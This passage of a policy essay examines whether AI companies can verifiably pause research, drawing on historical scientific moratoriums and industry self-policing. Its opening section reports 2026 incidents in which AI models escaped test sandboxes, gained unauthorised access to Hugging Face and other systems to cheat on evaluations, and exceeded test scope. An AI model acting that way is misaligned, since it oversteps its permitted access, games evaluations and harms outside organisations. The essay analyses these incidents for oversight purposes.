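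By May 2026 the Forum had argued in an issue brief that this exchange and incident reporting serve different purposes, and that a scheme conflating them may be too broad for anyone to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The distinction is sensible. An engineer who learns of a new attack wants to warn other engineers quickly and in confidence, and the Forum's arrangement meets that need. But officials who investigate an accident need a record that the company cannot keep to itself, and the arrangement does not provide one.

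### How the Hugging Face incident became known

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. The company thought the attack was too advanced for a lone human hacker but could not say who was responsible, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face*. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken in during a test to cheat on the evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental system.

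Hugging Face could see the intrusion, but OpenAI had the records that connected it to a test. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's cooperation and said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had described a separate case a day earlier, in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that by the end of July OpenAI had found that the Hugging Face incident affected more outside organisations than it had first reported.

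On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 old transcripts, the records of what its models did. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff noticed that the search had missed some tests and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had an AI model read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the searches. In all four cases a contractor's test had connected the model to the internet by mistake.

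For about seven months, Anthropic did not know of an incident in its own records. Sharing files with an outsider helped reveal it before the outsider had read them. This is a practical reason for outside review, and for caution about any scheme that relies on companies to report what they have noticed.

Testers can also report incidents. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute published an account of its own cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, its normal practice at the time, and has since stopped doing so. The public learned of this case from a government body with no product to sell, although the Institute was reporting a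 failure in its own testing.

A company that discloses an incident gets the first chance to explain it. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents involving its model Claude were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included the episode in a list of complaints, and Amodei replied that it could have been handled better (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Outsiders can dispute an explanation like this only if they have the underlying records or an independent account of them.

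The incidents led to demands for more permanent arrangements. An open letter in September called for independent watchdogs inside AI companies. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president argued that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had done (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Anthropic's announcement about METR two weeks later partly met the letter's demand, but Anthropic chose the evaluators and kept the right to redact.

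On 13 October more than 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, proposed an international body to standardise containment practices and keep a register of failures. Companies would report every security incident in which a model broke containment, and the reports would eventually be made public (Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a "technology stability board" that would also oversee testing and model releases.

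A register of incidents would let engineers learn from failures at other companies and let outsiders see whether failures were becoming more common. It would be less useful for enforcing a pause, because a training run that goes as planned produces no incident. A careful laboratory that searched hundreds of millions of transcripts might also look worse than one that never searched, unless the register recorded how thoroughly each company had searched.

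### Employees who speak out

Employees know about things the other channels don't reveal, such as unreleased models, new training methods and warnings that managers ignored, and they can tell a journalist or official without the company's permission. But most employees know only part of what happens in a large company, and outsiders may be unable to check an anonymous account. Some employees may also fear for their jobs after the dismissals at OpenAI.

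Legal protection for AI employees who raise concerns depends on what they report and to whom. Whistleblower laws commonly protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of the research that worries AI employees is legal. In 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to punish staff who raised concerns publicly after other channels had failed.

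California's 2025 law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, partly fills the gap. It protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks when they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law may not cover an engineer who builds models but has no safety duties, and it does not give the same protection to someone who goes to a newspaper. The European Commission's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act.

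These protections work best when an employee can point to a specific danger. Someone who sees colleagues quietly resume a project the company had promised to pause might struggle to show that the project alone posed a catastrophic risk. A company that wanted rivals to trust its promise could use its employment contracts to let staff report a broken pause to an agreed outsider.

### Why research is harder to watch than release

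Large data centres are the most visible part of frontier AI, because they take months to build and outsiders can study them without permission. Released models are the next most visible, because anyone can try them, though even expert testers may not discover everything they can do. Unreleased models are much less visible, and outsiders usually learn about them through the company's own disclosures, invited evaluators, employees or an accident. New algorithms are even harder to detect, because a researcher may be able to test an idea on a few chips and explain it to a colleague in minutes, without any visible change to the building.

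A norm against releasing a certain kind of model is therefore far easier to uphold than a norm against developing it, because a release is public and rivals find out the same day. Development may leave no outward sign until the company launches a product, and by then the company could have built the lasting lead that Fudenberg and Koh describe. The company can also benefit from the model before any launch by using it for research, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already being used this way.

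For rivals to rely on a research pause, each company would have to give outsiders continuing access to its computing records and project plans, and let them say publicly whether the pause had held. The outside auditors whom six companies have agreed to hire might do this, if their terms allow it. They could keep the technical details secret, as METR did in November, because a rival deciding whether to continue its own pause mainly needs to know whether the other company has stopped the research.

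## Scientists who tried to stop their own research in physics and biology

Scientists in other fields have asked one another to hold back dangerous work, with even fewer ways to check whether others complied than AI companies have. They read journals and heard news from colleagues, but nobody inspected laboratories. Physicists tried to keep results on nuclear fission secret in 1939 and 1940. Biologists later tried to halt some experiments on recombinant DNA, transmissible bird flu, human embryo editing and mirror-image bacteria. Governments and funders eventually became involved in most of these cases, which allows a comparison between what scientists achieved alone and what they achieved with help.

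### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons. If enough of these split other nuclei, the resulting chain reaction can drive a reactor or a bomb. In early 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons each fission released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was then in New York, wanted the research to continue but did not want the answer published. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the plan that Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled to Paris at the end of March. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

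Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first approach with "Nuts!" but later agreed to delay his own paper because Szilard and Edward Teller outnumbered him. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that physicists could hide anything important from the military. A rival group in Washington also went along. The organisers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

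Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its results after a muddled request. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls telling Joliot in February that nothing should be published if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a vaguer letter, in which Szilard wrote that steps might perhaps be necessary and that he would send a cable if anyone agreed on them. Weeks passed without a cable, and a letter from Fermi did not mention secrecy. The French team published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

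When the cable finally came, the French found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees were promoting. They feared losing credit, and with it money for research on nuclear power. A press report had also given the false impression that the Washington group had already published the main finding. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth's official history for the American government, attributes the French refusal to a letter that appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart's fuller explanation is more convincing because it draws on the cables and the team's recollections.

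The 1939 scheme collapsed about a week after the cable. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

A second attempt to keep fission research secret was more successful. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940. That spring he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that, without Turner realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb, using the element later called plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step on that route because they had not seen its connection with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which would decide whether to release them. He promised authors that their papers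 would eventually be published with the original date.

The editors agreed while German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Smyth reports complete cooperation, although the committee had no legal power.

No one abandoned this second scheme. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that it turned in stages into military secrecy between 1939 and 1943. The American bomb project took over the working system of publication restraint that the physicists had built. Such secrecy can be part of a race, because it slows rivals without slowing the people who keep the secret.

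#### The graphite measurements

Weart thought that keeping one measurement secret might have changed the course of the Second World War. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi kept the figure secret at the request of George Pegram, a senior colleague. German physicists later concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how governments might restrict AI research, quotes a similar account from a history of American classification.

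Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports, and their findings weaken the claim considerably. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, here in millibarns, and a good moderator has a low one. These are the figures that matter:

| Measurement or estimate | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Fermi and Anderson, pure carbon, 1940 | 3.0 |
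| Bothe and Jensen, German graphite, January 1941 | 9.2 |
| Bothe and Jensen, pure carbon, January 1941 | 7.5, give or take 1 |
| Highest value at which a reactor could work, by a German calculation | 7.8 |
| Pure carbon, by modern calculation | about 3.2 |

American physicists made the same two mistakes as Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen. Both groups used too low a figure for how often carbon scatters neutrons, which distorted their absorption results by about a fifth. Bothe also burned some graphite and measured the ash to find out how much of the absorption came from impurities, not knowing that boron, a very strong absorber, escapes during burning. Fermi ran the same test that month and was equally puzzled by the missing boron. Fermi's good result of 1940 was partly luck, since a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

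Bothe might have suspected his sample sooner if Fermi had published his value of 3.0, but Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same value from theory. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle also found the boron impurity within months of Bothe's experiment. By February 1942 the German army knew about the impurity but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. American physicists had found a supplier in Pennsylvania with exceptionally clean petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite. Germany had stopped importing American coke in January 1940 and needed its own coke for steel.

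Park and colleagues conclude that a graphite reactor was infeasible for Germany in 1942, and they make a strong case that secrecy did not cause the German decision. It is harder to say whether publication in 1940 would have made any difference. It would have come almost two years before the army's review, and Hanle's institute had already found that sugar yields carbon with almost no boron. German officials might have paid for a serious search if they had seen an encouraging American figure.

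MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a longer study by Grace, reasonably concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have mattered little because that project fell far behind for other reasons. Secrecy also hindered the Allies. British physicists, who had not seen Fermi's figure either, followed the French refugees in preferring heavy water. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that scholars are still divided over secrecy, with some arguing that it damages deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.

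### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other American scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would put DNA from cancer viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. The group did not ask colleagues to put off experiments that joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, only to be cautious with them.

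The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique, and James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments in 1971 after a colleague objected. No laboratory openly refused to join, but the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that voluntary guidelines would become law, and Watson soon wanted the restrictions lifted.

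The moratorium lasted seven months, and no one is known to have broken it. It ended in February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference grounds. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Researchers would do riskier work in more secure laboratories, using bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The participants kept a few experiments off limits.

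The agreement at Asilomar carried no penalties, but the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in June 1976 did. The NIH paid for much of the biomedical research at American universities, so a scientist who ignored the guidelines risked losing research funding. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the necessary approval. The guidelines did not bind private companies, which did not depend on this money.

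The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. The agenda also did not cover ownership, although Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique a few months before the meeting. Members of the public had no vote, and residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not consider the matter settled. In 1976 their city council temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the next year it passed its own safety law.

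If Berg's group had not called for a moratorium, some laboratories would probably have done the postponed experiments in 1974, most likely without harm. The NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years because the feared dangers had not appeared. The moratorium may have had more effect on politics. Members of Congress introduced several bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none, perhaps partly because a working set of rules already existed.

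### Transmissible bird flu, from 2012

By 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals.

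Most of the leading flu laboratories agreed to the pause, and no prominent one publicly refused. The signatories still thought the work was valuable, and wanted time to explain its benefits and let governments review their rules. The main opposition came from outside critics, who wanted a much longer pause or thought nobody should have done the experiments.

The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over because they thought it had served its purpose. Laboratories with American money still had to wait for the US government to finish its new funding rules.

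The pause probably delayed follow-up experiments by about a year. The two groups had already finished their most controversial work before it began. Journals published both papers in full by June 2012, after an American advisory board dropped its objection to releasing the details.

The researchers also decided when the pause ended, so it could last only as long as they were willing to continue it. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials exempted some projects, but because the government controlled the funding, it could maintain the halt until December 2017 despite opposition from many scientists in the field.

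### Editing heritable human genes

If a scientist edits the genes of a human embryo and a child develops from it, the child's descendants may inherit the change. CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, made such editing practical in the 2010s. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said that it would be irresponsible to try embryo editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. They did not object to laboratory work on embryos that would not be implanted.

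The American and British academies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences sponsored the meeting, so the norm had support in the countries that led the field. But it was vaguer than Berg's request, because nobody had said what would count as broad agreement. In 2017 a committee of the American academies described conditions under which clinical trials might be acceptable, which a scientist who wanted to proceed could read as encouragement.

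No major scientific body rejected the norm, but He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, ignored it. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He must have implanted the embryos some months earlier, so the norm had held for a little over two years. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had told him they disapproved, but none warned the public, and they had no obvious body to report him to.

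In 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a formal moratorium on such work in March 2019. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison later that year, and China then made such work an explicit crime. In the five years after He's announcement, no other scientist reported the birth of a gene-edited child.

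The norm's effect is hard to isolate because many countries already banned the practice by law. Without the norm, more fertility clinics might have tried it, since they had the equipment and patients willing to pay. He Jiankui's case shows how little protection a norm offers when one determined person can do the experiment with a small team.

### Mirror-image bacteria, since December 2024

Many of the molecules of life exist in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria. They called on researchers not to build one, and on funders not to pay for the attempt, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

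Some of the signatories had worked towards this goal, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave it up. No group has publicly insisted on its right to build the organism. Scientists disagree mainly about how early to stop. Chemists want mirror-image proteins as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins, would help them greatly but would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium.

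The norm has lasted two years, but this is weak evidence of its strength because the 38 scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. Even without the call, there would almost certainly be no mirror bacterium today, though more laboratories might be working on its parts. The best reason to expect the norm to last is that it came early enough that few researchers have built careers on the project and no company depends on it for revenue.

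### What larger collections of cases add

Several researchers have looked for cases of restraint across many technologies. Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet version of the internet and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Maas has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further study.

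The reasons for restraint vary widely. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic quarrels delayed India's nuclear weapons. But in a few cases Maas finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. He thinks the record is mixed but better than one would expect if states had pursued only their rational interests.

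AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is stricter, including only cases in which someone could expect to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that AI Impacts has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case that has not yet been investigated.

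Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concludes from the three cases that scientists have unusual influence while a field is young. However, a norm that depends on the disapproval of a few eminent people can collapse when one of them changes sides. Many climate scientists long treated research on cooling the planet with reflective particles as taboo, but after Paul Crutzen, a prominent member of the field, published a paper on it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

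Regulation lasted longer in Korzekwa's other cases. Officials take the blame if they approve something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they have good reason to refuse. Restrictions also reinforced themselves. Opposition to nuclear power led companies to build fewer plants, which gave them fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

Selection bias distorts all such collections in both directions. Restraint that worked early may leave no trace, because historians can't count a dangerous experiment that a scientist thought of and never mentioned, whereas everyone remembers the weapons that states built. Maas argues that this makes people too pessimistic.

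However, people may have abandoned a technology only because it was unattractive. A nuclear-powered aircraft was expensive as well as dangerous, so its cancellation is weak evidence of whether anyone would give up something profitable. Korzekwa regards a version of this problem as the biggest reason to doubt the AI Impacts cases. Geoengineering, for example, might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but it is unclear who could collect the money.

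Even a complete list of successes would not show how often restraint works. To measure that, someone would have to list cases where scientists were tempted to go ahead, without knowing the outcomes, and then count how many held back. Nobody has done this. The five cases above can't show it either, since they are famous largely because scientists argued about them in public. They are more useful for learning what helps restraint succeed than for estimating how often it does.

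### The conditions that recur

Four conditions appear repeatedly where scientists managed to stop:

| Case | Few laboratories | Narrowly defined experiment | Common funder | Little lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fission, 1940 | Yes, within the United States | Fairly | No | Yes, once war had begun |
| Recombinant DNA | Fairly | Yes | Yes, in the United States | Yes |
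| Bird flu | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Heritable editing | No | Fairly | No | Not for He |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | At the final step | Partly | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Fairly | Rarely | No | No |

Agreement is easier among a few laboratories because the people involved know one another and would soon hear of a defection, but a small number is not enough on its own. In March 1939, only Joliot's team and the Columbia physicists were measuring the neutrons from fission, and one refusal still prevented an agreement. Only a few companies can train frontier AI models, but they have rivals close behind them, so a pact among today's leaders might not include next year's.

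A narrow definition makes a breach easy to spot and lets scientists carry on with the rest of their work. Berg's group named only two kinds of experiment, so most of biology could continue, while the 2015 summit was less clear about when editing might begin. AI developers can define a training run by its size, but the same run may produce both a medical assistant and a system that can break into computers.

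A shared funder can keep a norm in force after enthusiasm for it fades, as the NIH did after Asilomar, and can extend it to scientists who never agreed with it. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, get their money from many investors and customers, most of whom want faster progress.

The physicists failed to withhold their results in 1939 but succeeded in 1940, and the best explanation is that they had less to lose by waiting the second time. In 1939, the French stood to lose priority and funds. A year later, Breit promised that delayed papers would keep their original dates, and the war had made secrecy seem a duty. Berg's colleagues lost a few months and had plenty of other experiments to do. AI companies have more to lose by waiting. Maas notes that some abandoned technologies promised no profit until after a long period of development, which is less true of AI.

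Some scientific moratoriums in AI are still possible under these conditions. Companies could agree much more easily not to run a specific experiment whose results nobody can sell, such as deliberately training a model to copy itself onto outsiders' computers, than to stop automating their own research.

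## Industries that policed themselves

Companies that hold back for safety often have to limit what they sell, which few of the scientists who paused their research had to do. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities and makers of synthetic DNA have all tried to police themselves, and outsiders can partly measure how well each did.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also hurt other chemical companies, because most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash points out that trade associations tend to impose environmental codes on their members in industries that people distrust. In 1989 the main American association of chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care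 and made it a condition of membership.

The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They specified what companies had to do but not what results to achieve. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose by how much and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year the chief executive signed the company's assessment of its own progress, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the programme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

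King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used a government register in which American factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but these owned about a third of the plants. The comparison took four steps:

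1. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and added up each plant's emissions.
2. For every year and line of business, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate.
3. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from one year to the next.
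4. They compared the changes at member and non-member companies, allowing for such differences as size, how well known the company was, and how dirty it had been to begin with.

Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter method found no significant difference, but it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither result suggests that the programme reduced pollution. Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited the programme.

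The usual explanation begins with free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. In a hypothetical industry of 160 equal companies, each can clean up its plants for $1 million. Each cleanup improves the whole industry's reputation, which is worth $20 million in total but only $125,000 to each company. A company would lose money by cleaning up, although all 160 would gain if they all did it. A larger company that received a tenth of the benefit, or $2 million, would clean up whatever the others did. Consistent with this, King and Lenox found that large and well-known companies were more likely to be members.

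Adverse selection makes the problem worse. If nobody checks, the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to join, because membership makes them look clean. Once inside, they can adopt the codes on paper without following them, which economists call moral hazard. Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business. But King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies into the programme after 1990, so the evidence that it attracted polluters is weaker than the evidence that it failed to change them.

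Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, revisited the question with 2,735 plants and data up to 2001. Some companies might have joined because their pollution was hard to reduce, which would make the programme look worse than it was. To correct for this, the researchers predicted membership from factors that should not directly affect a plant's pollution, such as the regulations that applied to the same company's other plants. They still found no reduction. By some of their estimates, membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution, relative to its size, by 7% to 9%, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's normal progress.

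The codes covered industrial accidents as well as pollution. In separate work, the same two economists found that members had substantially fewer accidents than comparable non-members. This is an important qualification, and it makes sense because an explosion is expensive for the company that has it, while neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution.

In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), industry representatives told the Duke Chronicle that a new management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that outsiders would verify a mandatory security programme. The poor results therefore apply to the earlier version, which relied on companies to assess themselves.

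### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December the American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. No law required this, but every company licensed to run a commercial reactor has belonged to INPO ever since.

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the national Oil Spill Commission considered whether oil companies should copy INPO. Its *Changing Business as Usual* describes INPO's inspections. About every two years, some 20 people inspected each nuclear site, spending two weeks there and several more on preparation and review. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They examined equipment, training and management,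 and watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who understood the plants.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the chief executives into a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At dinner, in front of everyone, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1. The other executives had good reason to care about a bad grade and could lend the struggling utility some of their own experts.

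The public does not see the grades. INPO defends this in its contribution to *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO argues that staff will speak frankly to inspectors only if they know the information will stay private. The drawback is that people who live near a plant cannot find out what its inspectors think of it.

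Two outside bodies, an insurer and the NRC, add consequences to a bad grade. The utilities jointly own the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sees INPO's assessments and charges well-run sites less. If a utility left INPO, the insurer's board would quickly discuss whether to stop covering it. When INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the utility to report the breach, and makes sure the NRC hears of it if the utility does not.

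The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed this help. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees who slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but it could not get the owner to deal with the problems satisfactorily, and the NRC finally ordered the plant to shut down. After the shutdown, a panel that INPO had convened condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

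American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. Automatic emergency shutdowns are far less common than in the 1980s, and the median plant can now produce more than 93% of its maximum output over time. It is harder to say how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined and researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its rules after the same accident, and operators gained decades of experience. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gave the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO inspected some plants with too little rigour, and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

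Utilities also had a financial reason to improve. Place told Camacho (2026), for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A plant that follows INPO's advice may therefore be both safer and more profitable. This helps explain why utilities cooperated, but it also means INPO seldom asked them to give up much.

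Newcomers to the industry may not want to join this system. Nine companies are taking part in a US government programme to get new kinds of reactor running quickly, and in April 2026 only one of them belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the others, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. At the same time, the NRC planned to inspect existing plants less, partly because it trusted the industry's safety culture. If that culture depends on the regulator's power to step in, as it did at Peach Bottom, fewer inspections may weaken it.

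### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA by post from companies that make it. Most of it is harmless, but some could help someone make a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check both the customer and the sequence. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes.

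Such a large share suggests good protection only if the checks work. In October 2023 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested them with the FBI's approval. The team placed lightly disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. It used the name of an organisation that did no laboratory experiments. Esvelt (2024), who led the team, told the US Senate that 36 of 38 providers shipped DNA. Only one company recognised the danger and asked for proof of biosafety approval, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024).

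Twelve of the 13 consortium members in the test shipped the fragments, as did 24 of the 25 other companies, a figure obtained by subtraction. The numbers are too small to prove that membership makes no difference, and companies might have refused undisguised orders more often. But the pattern matches Responsible Care, where companies that had signed up to a code did no better than companies that had not.

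*Progress and Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that most companies built their own screening systems for internal use, and that the industry had no common test to compare them. A member could keep its promise to screen with a weak system and not know that it was weak. Careful screening also takes up a growing share of a company's costs as DNA gets cheaper. A provider that checks every doubtful order may lose customers to one that ships the same day.

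This gives companies that screen properly a reason to want a law that binds their competitors, and governments have begun to act. A White House order of October 2023 called for ways to stress-test screening, according to UNMC, the University of Nebraska's medical centre. In 2024 the White House published rules that would require scientists with federal funding to buy from companies that screen. In 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. A Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would go further by requiring commercial providers to screen, according to *SplitScreen*, a paper from a hackathon on AI and biology.

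### Could AI companies copy the reactor operators?

People who think AI companies can police themselves often argue that these companies share a reputation, much as reactor operators do. The argument has some merit. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the Senate held a hearing on attacks by AI agents in general, not just on OpenAI. The small number of leading companies also makes self-policing easier. If the imaginary industry above had five equal companies instead of 160, each would receive $4 million of the $20 million benefit, so a company would profit from spending $1 million to clean up even if no other company did.

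Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but they went on polluting. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think, without dealing with the problem. Reactor operators have more at stake. An accident at one plant can close others, as when Germany shut down its nuclear industry after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, emphasises that American operators must also help to pay for a serious accident at anyone else's plant, which in effect makes them one another's insurers. An AI company doesn't have to pay for a rival's accident, and it might even gain the rival's customers.

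Shared reputation is therefore likely to work best against sudden, visible failures, such as a model escaping from a test. It will probably do less about a risk that builds up slowly inside a laboratory, because people cannot blame the industry for something they have not noticed.

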